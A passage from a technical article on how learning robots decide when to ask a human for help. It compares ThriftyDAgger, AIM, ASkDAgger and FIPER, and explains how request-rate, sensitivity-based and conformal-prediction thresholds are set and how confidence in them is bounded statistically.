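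Few recorded steps reach the goal, so Hoque and colleagues filled 10 percent of each training batch with steps that do. They also ran 10 test episodes with the robot's current policy after every 2,000 steps to keep the estimate up to date. The method therefore needs a way to recognise a finished task, but nobody has to label failures. Unlike the cost rule, it doesn't need the estimate to be a calibrated probability.

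In the main experiments, the target request rate was 1 percent, so ThriftyDAgger sets the novelty and risk thresholds at the 0.99 quantile of each score over the states the robot has visited. The robot asks for help if either score exceeds its threshold. Between 1 and 2 percent of past states would therefore have triggered a request, depending on how much the novel and risky states overlap. A novel state triggers a request even if its estimated risk is low, because the risk network is unreliable far from its training data.

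Once a person has control, the robot takes over again only when both of these conditions hold:

- The squared distance between its proposed action and the person's action is below the average for states that people have controlled.
- Its risk is below the median for the states it has visited.

A robot may ask for help when its risk enters the top 1 percent, but it can resume only once its risk falls below the median. As in LazyDAgger, the gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching but also makes interventions long. The target rate limits how often the robot asks for help but not how long each intervention lasts. A designer who wants shorter interventions can replace the median with a higher quantile.

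The thresholds are recalculated after each episode, as the robot retrains and its scores change. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the target rate could also change. It could be lower at night, when fewer operators are available, and higher in training than in deployment.

### ThriftyDAgger's results

The researchers used each method to train a robot on the ring task (a form of peg insertion) for 10,000 steps, during which control could pass between robot and person. They then tested the trained robots alone and with a person available. In HG-DAgger, the person watches and decides when to intervene. The counts of human actions below exclude the 2,687 in the original demonstrations.

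| Method | Human actions in training | Successes alone, of 100 | Successes with help, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 1,540 | 24 | 17 |
| LazyDAgger | 996 | 48 | 11 |
| HG-DAgger | 1,705 | 57 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 2,555 | 49 | 12 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 936 | 49 | 18 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 4,153 | 73 | 20 |

ThriftyDAgger did best, ahead even of HG-DAgger, in which a person chose when to step in. Removing either score reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes by 24. But its long interventions gave it 2.4 times as many human actions to learn from as HG-DAgger, which probably explains part of its lead. The extra actions can't explain all of it, because the version without the novelty score received 50 percent more human actions than HG-DAgger and still did worse.

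These results give little evidence about the quantile rule, because no experiment compared a quantile with a well-chosen fixed threshold on the same score. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger used different scores, and the researchers set their thresholds by hand without matching them to the 1 percent target. SafeDAgger's threshold, 0.008, came from earlier work and marked about 20 percent of states as unsafe. The two reduced versions of ThriftyDAgger each removed one of the two scores but still used a quantile to set the threshold for the other.

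On two other tasks, the lead over human-chosen interventions was smaller or absent. In simulated block stacking, ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone 52 times out of 100, compared with 56 for HG-DAgger and 40 for LazyDAgger. Hoque and colleagues also trained a real surgical robot to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using only camera images. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 further steps, the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts, while one that learned only from demonstrations never succeeded. HG-DAgger succeeded in 10 of 15, a difference that could easily be chance.

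The ten-person study is better evidence about the burden on people. Each participant supervised three simulated robots on the ring task while playing a matching-pairs card game. When a chime signaled that a robot needed help, they paused the game and dealt with every robot in the queue before resuming. With HG-DAgger, they had no game and watched all three robots continuously. Each session lasted 350 steps, and the table gives averages per session.

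| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 22.1 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Seconds spent controlling robots | 448 | 415 | 533 | 365 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 3.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | 17.7 | 20.9 | – | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80 percent more tasks than with the next best method, and people found 58 percent more pairs. Participants also reported less frustration and mental effort with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. With SafeDAgger, they felt that the robot kept asking for help in very similar states. The number of requests probably explains much of this, and a higher threshold would have reduced SafeDAgger's requests too. But LazyDAgger made only about two more requests per session than ThriftyDAgger, and its robots completed far fewer tasks, so when robots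 ask for help and how long the help lasts also seem to matter.

### Predicting departures from the expert

Cai and colleagues kept the quantile but replaced the disagreement score. Their Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) trains a network to predict whether an expert would want to intervene. For each state in which the expert has acted, the network learns to output −1 for the expert's action and, if the agent's current action is too far from the expert's, +1 for the agent's action. Unlike variance, this signal can also rise when all the policies in an ensemble would make the same mistake, as long as the mistake differs from the expert's action.

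The network also learns to match its output in each state to 0.99 times its highest output in the next state. High values therefore spread to the states just before a departure, so the agent can request help before it makes the mistake. Without this part of the training, the success rate in a driving simulator fell from 82 to 57 percent.

AIM works as follows:

1. The expert watches the first two episodes and intervenes whenever the agent's action departs too far from the expert's, which provides the first training data.
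2. AIM sets the threshold at the 0.95 quantile of the network's outputs for the agent's actions, over states the agent has visited while in control.
3. When the output exceeds the threshold, the expert takes over until the agent's proposed action is within the average distance from the expert's.
4. After each demonstration, AIM updates the agent and the network and recalculates the threshold.

In the driving simulator, Cai and colleagues allowed each method up to 2,000 steps of expert involvement. The AIM agent used about 1,900 and then reached its destination in 82 percent of test episodes, compared with 60 percent for EnsembleDAgger, 58 percent for ThriftyDAgger and 84 percent for the expert. AIM therefore learned more in this task from roughly the same amount of help. In a grid world with rooms and doors, it succeeded in 63 percent of episodes after about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger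 succeeded in 42 percent after 2,000. Overall, the paper reports a 40 percent improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency.

In these experiments, AIM's threshold and ThriftyDAgger's novelty threshold were both set at the 0.95 quantile, and ThriftyDAgger's risk threshold was set at the 0.99 quantile. AIM's better results are therefore probably due more to its new signal than to the target rate.

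The savings are in expert steps, and the expert was a neural network trained for 20 million steps. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no experiments with humans and assumed the expert always acts correctly. Human operators take time to switch tasks and sometimes give bad demonstrations.

They also argue that AIM makes fewer requests as the agent improves because the network's outputs fall, but this can't be the full explanation. If every output fell by the same amount, the quantile would fall equally and the agent would request help just as often. Requests become rarer only if the states the agent now visits score lower than the older states in the comparison. This can happen when the agent has learned to avoid trouble but its records still contain the bad episodes. On a simple test road with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM had stopped requesting help by 4,000 steps, while ThriftyDAgger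 was still requesting it near the cones.

### The same share of requests from good and bad robots

The main objection to a target rate is that the robot requests help in the highest-scoring states whether or not they are dangerous. If more training cut each of the 20 scores above to a tenth of its value, the threshold would fall from 0.0120 to 0.0012, and the robot would still request help in the same two states. One of them would now score 0.0031, which was too low to trigger a request before the training.

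Even with a perfect score, a fixed request rate doesn't adjust to how much help a robot needs. Suppose the target is 10 percent and the score ranks 1,000 states exactly in order of danger. A poor robot that would fail in 300 of them makes 100 requests, all justified, and misses the other 200 failures. A good robot that would fail in 10 also makes 100 requests, of which 90 are false alarms. The operators see the same request rate in both cases, so they can't tell from it that the first robot needs three times as much help as it requests and the second only a tenth as much.

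Firouzkouhi and colleagues saw something similar on a task in which a simulated arm pushes an object. ThriftyDAgger requested the expert's action in about 1,290 of 2,000 steps, whether it started with 1,000 expert examples or 20,000. With the same increase in examples, requests from EnsembleDAgger, whose threshold was fixed, fell from 1,415 to 987. The researchers had to set different targets for ThriftyDAgger on their three tasks (10, 25 and 40 percent). They used trial and error to find the lowest target at which the robot usually learned each task, and did not base the targets on anyone's availability.

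The benefit of help at a given rate depends on how well the score ranks the cases. In the tests for *VLAConf*, a simulated robot succeeded in about 266 of 300 episodes alone. When an expert policy briefly took over in the 30 episodes with the highest risk scores, successes rose to 284. Help in 27 random episodes raised them only to 269. Targeted help in 90 episodes gave 276 successes, though the drop from 284 may be due to chance. The researchers ranked the episodes using complete recordings, which a robot wouldn't have when deciding whether to request help during an episode.

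A constant request rate does less harm in training than in deployment, because the robot can learn from an answer even when it would have got through the state alone. Unnecessary requests also do little harm if operators are already on shift with nothing else to do. Most operators would have other things to do, though, as the participants with the card game did.

One remedy is to treat the target as a ceiling and add a minimum score, so that the robot asks only if its score exceeds both the quantile and the minimum. With a minimum of 0.01, the robot in the example would ask in two states before the extra training and in none afterwards, when its highest score is 0.0076. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used a similar idea for a fleet of 100 simulated robots that shared a fixed number of human supervisors. Available supervisors go to the robots with the highest priority, but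 a robot with zero priority gets no help even if a supervisor is available. Methods based on uncertainty use a threshold to determine which robots are uncertain enough to need a person.

A minimum threshold reduces false alarms from a good robot but doesn't reduce the poor robot's 200 missed failures. That robot needs a bigger budget or more training. The minimum also reintroduces a fixed number in the units of the score, and choosing that number well requires some knowledge of the scores that precede failures.

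## Setting the threshold by the share of known failures it catches

In the last example, the poor robot missed 200 of its 300 failures because the target allowed only 100 requests. A designer can instead fix the sensitivity, say at 95 percent, and let that determine the request rate. With the same perfect score, the poor robot would then make 285 requests per 1,000 episodes and the good robot 10.

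This rule directly controls the share of failures that nobody gets a chance to prevent, which is what matters most for safety. Like a target rate, it doesn't require putting a number on how bad a failure is. It also ties requests for help to whether the robot fails, rather than to how unfamiliar the scene is. *EqC* (2026), which presents a method for robots that keep learning, argues for this because a capable robot may handle an unfamiliar scene well, so a takeover would only disrupt it. The same robot may fail in a familiar scene if an object slips.

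Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) tried an early version of this in *HG-DAgger*. They logged an ensemble's disagreement each time a human driver took over, and set the threshold at the average of the last quarter of the log. They used the last takeovers because the policy by then most resembled the finished one. But an average can leave about half of those takeovers below the threshold, so a designer who wants to catch 95 percent of failures has to set it lower.

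### From labelled episodes to a threshold

The procedure has four steps:

1. Let the trained robot work alone on episodes kept out of training, somewhere it can fail without doing harm.
2. Label each episode a success or a failure.
3. For each episode, record the highest disagreement score up to the last moment when help could still work.
4. Lower the threshold until the required share of failures have a recorded score above it, then stop.

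The time limit in step 3 matters because failed episodes often run longer than successful ones, which gives the score more chances to cross the threshold. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) show in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* that this can mislead. On one set of simulated tasks, an alarm based only on elapsed time would catch every failure, with false alarms in 10 percent of successes. But when they cut every episode off at the length of the shortest success, elapsed time was no better than chance at separating failures from successes.

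An invented calibration set has 500 episodes, of which 100 failed. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful episodes in which the robot requests help, which equals one minus the specificity.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Episodes with a request | False-alarm rate a 30% budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 60% | 3% | 14% | 22.5% |
| 0.030 | 80% | 8% | 22% | 17.5% |
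| 0.015 | 90% | 18% | 32% | 15.0% |
| 0.008 | 95% | 30% | 43% | 13.8% |
| 0.004 | 99% | 55% | 64% | 12.8% |

The second and third columns show that false alarms rise faster at high sensitivity. Going from 60 to 80 percent sensitivity adds 5 points of false alarms, while going from 95 to 99 percent adds 25. A designer who needs 95 percent sensitivity would choose a threshold of 0.008.

The last column is the budget line. If a share f of episodes would fail, the sensitivity is S and the false-alarm rate is A, the share of episodes with a request is

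fS + (1 − f)A

Setting this equal to the budget b and solving for A gives the line A = (b − fS)/(1 − f). With f at 20 percent and b at 30 percent, the curve crosses this line between the second and third rows, at a sensitivity of about 88 percent. A team that insists on 95 percent sensitivity needs either enough people to help in 43 percent of episodes or a score that better separates failures from successes. Even if the robot failed in only 5 percent of episodes and the curve stayed the same, 95 percent sensitivity would require help in 33 percent of episodes.

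Catching a failure also doesn't guarantee preventing it. *VLA Handover* (Nishio, 2026) tested a small robot model that hands control to a larger model on a server when two scores cross their thresholds. In 500 simulated episodes, the small model alone failed 81 times. The thresholds caught 76 of these failures, a sensitivity of 94 percent, and also triggered handovers in 28 of the 419 successes. But the larger model rescued only 53 of the 76, or 65 percent of all 81 failures. A much lower threshold triggered handovers in 382 of the 419 episodes that the small model had completed alone, and 75 of those 382 then failed. Overall success fell to 82.8 percent, slightly below the small model's 83.8 percent. A person might rescue more episodes than the larger model did, but the designer should still measure the share of failures prevented as well as the share caught.

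### How many failures are enough

Suppose the calibration set contains 59 failures and the threshold catches them all. If the true sensitivity were 95 percent, the chance of this would be

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485

The chance of catching every failure would be even smaller at any lower sensitivity, so we can say with 95 percent confidence that the sensitivity exceeds 95 percent. With 58 failures, the chance of catching them all at 95 percent sensitivity would be 5.1 percent, just above the 5 percent limit.

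The Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, extends this to any number of misses. If the threshold catches k of n failures, the lower bound is the value of s that solves

Σ C(n, i) sⁱ (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, with i running from k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i failures out of n. The left side is the chance of catching k or more if the true sensitivity is s, so the bound is the lowest sensitivity that the result doesn't rule out. When the threshold catches every failure, the bound simplifies to 0.05^(1/n). Scholz (2007) derives it directly in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*. The bound is also cautious, because the real confidence level is at least the stated one (*Lower System Reliability Bounds from Binary Failure Data Using Bootstrapping*, 2006).

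| Failures caught | Observed sensitivity | Lower bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 74% |
| 59 of 59 | 100% | 95% |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 90% |
| 99 of 100 | 99% | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 100% | 99% |

In the invented example, the threshold of 0.008 caught 95 of 100 failures, which supports a claim of catching only about 90 percent of failures. To claim 95 percent with confidence, the designer can miss at most one of the 100, which requires lowering the threshold to 0.004. The share of episodes with a request then rises from 43 to 64 percent. Collecting more failures would allow a higher threshold.

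Robot experiments rarely have this many failures. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 99 percent of 77 failures in simulation and raised false alarms in 3 percent of 88 successes. If it missed one failure, the lower bound on its catch rate is 94 percent. The paper's tests on a physical robot had 11 failures on one task and 14 on another, so catching all of them would have supported claims of only 76 and 81 percent. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 10 failed runs for each type of failure on a real robot, which supports a claim of at most 74 percent for any one type.

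The less often a robot fails, the more episodes it takes to collect failures. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports 238 failures in 8,000 episodes with a simulated robot. Two of the ten tasks accounted for 62 percent of them, and one task had none. At that rate, collecting 59 failures takes about 2,000 episodes. A robot that fails once in 200 attempts would need about 11,800, and retraining it could shift the scores and make the collected failures out of date.

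Failures are better counted by episode than by step. One failed episode may contain hundreds of steps with high scores, but neighbouring steps share the same causes, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of separate failures. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends keeping each episode entirely in one part of the data and resampling whole episodes to compute confidence intervals.

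### Choosing and testing on the same failures

The simplest version of the rule picks the highest threshold that catches 95 of 100 calibration failures. That threshold's true sensitivity will be below 95 percent about 62 percent of the time. The threshold is only just low enough for these particular failures, and another 100 would probably need a slightly different one.

The Clopper–Pearson bound still holds if the designer decides beforehand how many misses to accept, then lowers a single threshold until it reaches that number. The calculation depends only on how the failures rank, and conformal prediction uses the same idea. The bound weakens if the designer picks the most attractive point after seeing the whole curve, or tries several versions of the score and keeps the best. If a designer tested 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 95 percent, and their results were independent,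 the chance that at least one would catch all 59 failures would be 63 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single version. Versions tested on the same failures tend to succeed and fail together, so the real chance is between 5 and 63 percent.

Medical researchers have measured this effect. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) drew thousands of small samples from a pool of 44,503 people, about 10 percent of whom had major depression. In each sample, they chose the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity and estimated its accuracy on the same people. This overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. Those samples contained about 10 and 100 cases of depression, respectively, and a robot experiment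 could feasibly collect even 100 failures.

The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of failures and test it once on another. A designer who has too few failures to split can instead divide the permitted 5 percent chance of error among the 20 versions, which leaves 0.25 percent for each. The designer can then claim 95 percent sensitivity for the chosen version if it catches all 117 failures in a set of that size.

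### Missing labels once the robot is asking for help

The procedure so far assumes the robot ran unaided. Once the threshold is in use, the records become incomplete, because in many tasks only an expert can say whether a planned action is right, and the expert sees only the plans the robot asks about. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the example of a bank that learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan.

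Suppose a robot makes 100 bad plans and its threshold catches 60. The other 40 are never recorded, so the recorded sensitivity is 100 percent. If a designer then raises the threshold to catch 95 percent of recorded failures, it will catch 57 of the next 100 bad plans. After the next update it will catch about 54, even though the recorded sensitivity is 95 percent each time.

A threshold adjusted from interventions can get stuck for the same reason. In *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the robot lowers its threshold if the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, and raises it if its own plan matches the expert's actions. Episodes without an intervention leave the threshold unchanged, so if it starts so high that the robot never asks for help, this feedback can't lower it.

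When anyone can see a failure, such as a dropped cup, unaided episodes have labels. Jadhav and colleagues use the outcome of every episode to update their monitor. In this case, the episodes without labels are the ones a person took over, and these have high scores instead of low ones.

### ASkDAgger: tracking a chosen sensitivity

*ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic et al., 2025) addresses both gaps. When the robot asks for help, it shows the teacher its planned action, such as where it will pick up an object and put it down. The teacher approves the plan or rejects it and supplies a better one. This verdict shows whether the robot would have succeeded without help. The robot also makes some requests at random, whatever its score, to get verdicts on plans that it would otherwise carry out without asking.

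To set the threshold for a chosen sensitivity, the method repeats these steps as new verdicts come in:

1. Take the most recent scores and verdicts, going back far enough to include a minimum number of rejected plans (15 in the robot experiments).
2. Adjust the older scores for the general drift in scores as the model trains.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the verdicts, giving the chance of a bad plan at each score.
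4. Give each plan that the teacher didn't see a "pseudo-label", good or bad, drawn at random with the chance that the curve assigns to its score.
5. Find the threshold that catches the chosen share of bad plans, counting both real labels and pseudo-labels.
6. Repeat the random draw several times and use the median threshold.

The random requests catch some failures themselves, so the method has to correct for them. Let s be the sensitivity of the threshold alone and r the chance of a random request. The threshold catches a share s of failures. Random requests catch a share r of the remaining 1 − s, so the total sensitivity is

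S = s + r(1 − s)

Solving for s gives

s = (S − r) / (1 − r)

To reach a total sensitivity of 90 percent with random requests in 10 percent of cases, the threshold has to catch only 88.9 percent of known failures. With random requests in 20 percent of cases, it has to catch 87.5 percent. Total sensitivity can't be lower than r, the share of cases with random requests.

The designer can track specificity instead. Random requests interrupt a share r of the good plans that the threshold would let through, so a threshold with specificity c has a total specificity of c(1 − r), which can't exceed 1 − r. The third option is to set a minimum success rate for the robot and teacher together, assuming the teacher is always right. The correction has the same form as the one for sensitivity, with success rates in place of S and s. In this mode, requests fall to the random minimum once the robot reaches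 the target alone, which avoids the unnecessary requests that a good robot would have to make under a fixed rate.

Luijkx and colleagues tested the method most thoroughly on recognising handwritten digits. The score came from 16 runs of one network with different parts switched off at random, which substitutes for an ensemble and takes less computation. They tried nine sensitivity targets ten times each, with random requests in 10 percent of cases. The table shows results for three of the targets and the effect of removing a step.

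| Target sensitivity | Full method | Without pseudo-labels | Without drift adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.7% | 23.6% | 44.8% |
| 70% | 69.5% | 35.0% | 65.5% |
| 90% | 89.9% | 62.8% | 88.0% |

The full method meets its targets almost exactly. Without pseudo-labels, most verdicts are for cases with high scores, so the threshold ends up far too high. The results also show the floor, since with random requests in 20 percent of cases and a target of 10 percent, the actual sensitivity is 20 percent.

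However, the results imply that at the target of 90 percent sensitivity, the model also made requests for 45 percent of the digits it would have classified correctly. Doubling the random requests to 20 percent raised that share to about 50 percent.

The researchers also trained simulated robots to sort and pack objects on command, with a target sensitivity of 90 percent and random requests in 20 percent of cases. Sensitivity stayed close to the target on all the tasks, and again when a real robot arm learned to insert bolts into a model engine over 150 demonstrations. These tests show that the method can track a target sensitivity, but not that it needs fewer requests than a target rate would to catch the same number of failures. Its robots matched or beat those trained with ThriftyDAgger and needed fewer new demonstrations, but Luijkx and colleagues attribute this to the approved and corrected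 plans in the training data.

In the engine task, the teacher took an average of 3.7 seconds to approve a plan and 7.0 seconds to supply a new one, so a false alarm took about half as much of the teacher's time as a caught failure. This kind of review works only if the robot can wait and the teacher can judge a plan before the robot carries it out. That is possible for picking up a bolt but not for steering an arm many times a second.

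Random requests are also hard to fit into a small budget. A team that can answer requests on only 1 percent of steps can't answer random requests on 10 percent. If it lowers the random rate to 1 percent and the robot makes an undetected mistake on 1 step in 200, random requests will find one such mistake every 20,000 steps on average. Until then, the pseudo-labels at low scores depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, which can miss mistakes the robot makes confidently.

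### Failures of a kind absent from the calibration set

All these calculations assume that future failures resemble the recorded ones. Suppose the threshold caught 79 of 80 missed grasps and 16 of 20 dropped objects in the calibration data, for an overall sensitivity of 95 percent. If the robot moves to a site where 80 percent of failures are drops, the same threshold catches only 84 percent of failures.

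The calibration set gives no estimate for a kind of failure it doesn't contain, only a likely upper limit on how common that kind is. A kind that makes up 5 percent of failures has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once among 59 failures, so one that never appears probably makes up less than 5 percent, provided conditions stay the same.

A designer can test for this weakness by leaving out one kind of failure, setting the threshold on the others and counting how many of the omitted kind it catches. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) reports a similar test for image detectors whose thresholds adapt to poor image quality. Leaving random noise out of the training data raised the average error in the threshold only from 0.015 to 0.019, while leaving out blur from textured glass raised it from 0.011 to 0.110. The researchers ran each omission only once,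 but the difference suggests that success with one omitted kind is weak evidence of success with another.

Failure detectors for robots show similar gaps. *Foresight* (2026) tested a detector on episodes from a different robot policy than the one it was trained on. The detector ranked a failure above a success only 64 percent of the time, where chance is 50. One policy might always fail after missing the first object while another goes back for it, so a detector trained on the first may mistake the recovery for a failure. *FailBench* (2026) compares models that judge whether a robot's attempt succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. Models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Five of them could be compared directly with the model they started from, and all five were worse.

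Lowering the threshold helps only if the new failures still score higher than most successes. In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used the variance across an ensemble to decide when a laboratory robot should hand control to a simpler, rule-based program. With 15 networks, this raised the success rate for inserting a vial into a rack from 42 to 68 percent. But sometimes the robot left a vial slightly out of place and the variance never crossed the threshold. A threshold low enough to catch such a case could also trigger a handover in most successful episodes. Jones and colleagues propose adding force sensors, which could detect a badly seated vial even when the networks' outputs agree.

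## Setting the threshold to limit false alarms with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold without any recorded failures. The designer chooses a limit on the false-alarm rate, say 5 percent of the episodes in which the robot would have succeeded alone. Ranking the scores from past successes then gives a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate within this limit on average.

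Failures are rarer and more varied than successes, so they are harder to collect. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, show six ways a single policy failed to put a square on a peg, including dropping it early, dropping it late and leaving it tilted. They argue that collecting examples of every kind of failure is often infeasible.

The method also assumes nothing about the shape of the scores' distribution, whereas Platt scaling and ASkDAgger's pseudo-labels rely on an S-shaped curve. It does require the new episode to be exchangeable with the calibration episodes, meaning their joint distribution would be the same in any order. Independent attempts by the same robot at the same task under the same conditions meet this requirement.

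A team can choose the limit based on how many unnecessary interruptions it will accept. If its robots would complete 200 episodes a day unaided, a 5 percent limit means that at most 10 of those episodes, on average, will interrupt someone unnecessarily.

### The proof by ranks

Suppose a robot has completed 50 successful episodes, each with one score, and is about to complete another. We then sort all 51 scores from lowest to highest. If the episodes are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 51 places, because only its position in time sets it apart from the others.

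Now put the threshold at the kth smallest of the 50 calibration scores. The new score exceeds it only if at least k calibration scores are lower, which puts the new score somewhere from place k + 1 to place 51. There are 51 − k such places, so the chance of a false alarm is

(51 − k) / 51

| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 48th smallest score | 3/51 = 5.9% |
| 49th smallest score | 2/51 = 3.9% |
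| 50th smallest score | 1/51 = 2.0% |

The 49th smallest score is the lowest threshold that meets a 5 percent limit. For n calibration scores and a limit of α, the same argument gives

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 50 scores and a 5 percent limit, this is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49. Tied scores can only lower the false-alarm rate, because the robot asks only when its score is strictly above the threshold.

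The ordinary 0.95 quantile of 50 scores is the 48th, which allows slightly too many false alarms. Using n + 1 instead of n corrects this. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which presents a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected quantile and therefore calls its error level approximate. The correction matters more in small calibration sets. With 20 scores and a 10 percent limit, the uncorrected threshold is the 18th score, which gives false alarms in 14.3 percent of successes, while the corrected threshold is the 19th, which gives 9.5 percent.

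With fewer than 19 successes, no finite threshold can guarantee a 5 percent limit. With 18 scores, the threshold would have to be the 19th smallest, which doesn't exist. A new score has a 1 in 19 chance, or 5.3 percent, of exceeding the highest of the 18, so the robot could meet the limit only by never asking for help. With 19 successes, setting the threshold at the highest score gives exactly 5 percent. A 1 percent limit requires at least 99 successes.

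These percentages are averages over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. A particular set may happen to contain low scores, which would make the threshold too low. With 50 successes and the 49th-lowest score as the threshold, there is a 28 percent chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5 percent. A designer who wants more certainty can use the highest of 59 scores, which reduces that chance to 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. The same calculation gave the number of failures a designer needs to support a claim of 95 percent sensitivity.

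### One score for each episode

A robot computes a score at every step, but the proof limits false alarms only for whatever the designer ranks. If the designer ranks the scores of single steps and sets a limit of 1 percent, the limit applies to each step. An episode of the ring task can last 175 steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one alarm in a successful episode of that length would be

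1 − 0.99¹⁷⁵ = 0.83

Keeping the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent per episode would require a limit of about 0.03 percent per step. But neighbouring steps tend to have similar scores, so alarms come in clusters and fewer episodes contain one. If the scores rose and fell together in stretches of 35 steps, the episode would have only five independent chances of an alarm, and the chance of at least one alarm would be 4.9 percent instead of 83 percent. The designer rarely knows how closely the steps are related, so it's safer to reduce each episode to one number before ranking.

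The simplest choice is the highest score in the episode. An episode contains at least one alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. The designer can take the highest score from each of 50 successful episodes and use the 49th smallest of these as the threshold. A new success then has at most a 3.9 percent chance of any alarm, however its steps are related. This threshold limits the share of successful episodes with a false alarm, but not the number of alarms within one such episode.

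### Letting the threshold vary over time

A single threshold for the whole episode has to allow for its most uncertain moment. Suppose a robot's score is usually about 0.002 while it approaches a cup and 0.030 when it touches the cup. A threshold based on the highest score per episode might be 0.040. The robot then wouldn't ask for help if its score reached 0.020 during the approach, ten times the usual level.

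Xu and colleagues used functional conformal prediction, which extends the method to whole curves, to make the threshold follow the task. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the successful calibration episodes into two groups.
2. Use the first group to find the average score at each time t, written μ(t).
3. For each episode in the second group, find the largest amount by which its score ever exceeds μ(t), measured in units of a scale s(t). The scale can be larger at times when scores normally vary more.
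4. Find the corrected quantile of these largest excesses, q, and set the threshold at μ(t) + q × s(t).

Each episode in the second group provides one number, so the proof by ranks still applies. In the cup example, let s(t) be 1 throughout and q be 0.010. The threshold is then 0.012 during the approach and 0.040 at contact, so a score of 0.020 during the approach triggers a request.

This band needs more data because only the second group counts towards the minimum of 19. It relies on successful episodes having similar timing. If the robot misses the cup and grasps it on a second attempt, its score may peak when the band is low. The designer also needs enough calibration episodes that last as long as the new one.

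A simpler way to vary the threshold is to set it separately at each time step from that step's calibration scores. This makes the robot more sensitive, but the false-alarm limit then applies to each step, not to the whole episode.

### FIPER and its three thresholds

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compared these three types of threshold. Their method, FIPER, computes two scores from a single policy:

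- **Unfamiliar observations:** A network learns, from successful episodes, to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The inputs are the policy's internal summaries of what the robot observes. The first network's error is the score, and it tends to be larger for unfamiliar scenes.
- **Uncertain actions:** The policy generates 30 to 256 versions of its next movements. FIPER divides the space around the robot into cells and measures how widely the planned positions spread over them, using entropy. If half the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, their variance is high but their entropy can be low, because each half is concentrated in a few cells.

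FIPER adds up each score over recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds, so its false-alarm rate can't be higher than the rate for either score alone. If one score were enough to raise an alarm, the false-alarm rate could be as high as the sum of the two rates. To guarantee a 5 percent limit in that case, the designer could allow each score 2.5 percent, which would require at least 39 successful runs for calibration.

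The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). They used 50 successful episodes to calibrate each simulated task and 10 for each real one. They ran the tests on 1,500 simulated episodes and 40 real ones. In 1,050 of the simulated episodes and all the real ones, they had changed the conditions, for example by resizing the blocks or rotating the rope.

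The table gives averages over the five tasks and over false-alarm limits from 1 to 10 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so random guessing scores 50 percent. The last column shows when the alarm came in failures that FIPER caught, as a share of the maximum episode length.

| Threshold | False-alarm limit per episode | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
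|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score per episode | Yes | 59% | 13% | 73% | 45% |
| Band around the average | Yes | 72% | 16% | 78% | 47% |
| Separate threshold at each time | No | 91% | 35% | 78% | 30% |

FIPER's main results use the last type, which gives earlier warnings and catches the most failures but has no guarantee for the whole episode. Whether 35 percent is an acceptable false-alarm rate depends on the task. Römer and colleagues suggest that early warnings could justify it in surgery, while in a warehouse a misplaced object is often harmless and someone would have to check every false alarm.

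Even the two thresholds with a guarantee exceeded their limits, which averaged 5.5 percent. The researchers attribute this to the changed conditions, since the guarantee holds only for new successes that resemble the calibration episodes. Xu and colleagues saw a similar problem with real robots that folded towels and wiped up spills. When they changed the starting conditions, bands calibrated under the usual ones sometimes flagged nearly every success.

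FIPER's calibration also departed from the proof. The researchers trained the observation network on the same successes that they used to set its threshold, which probably made its errors on those episodes, and therefore the threshold, too low. On the real robots, 10 successes are enough for a finite threshold at a 10 percent false-alarm limit, but not at any of the nine stricter limits in the average.

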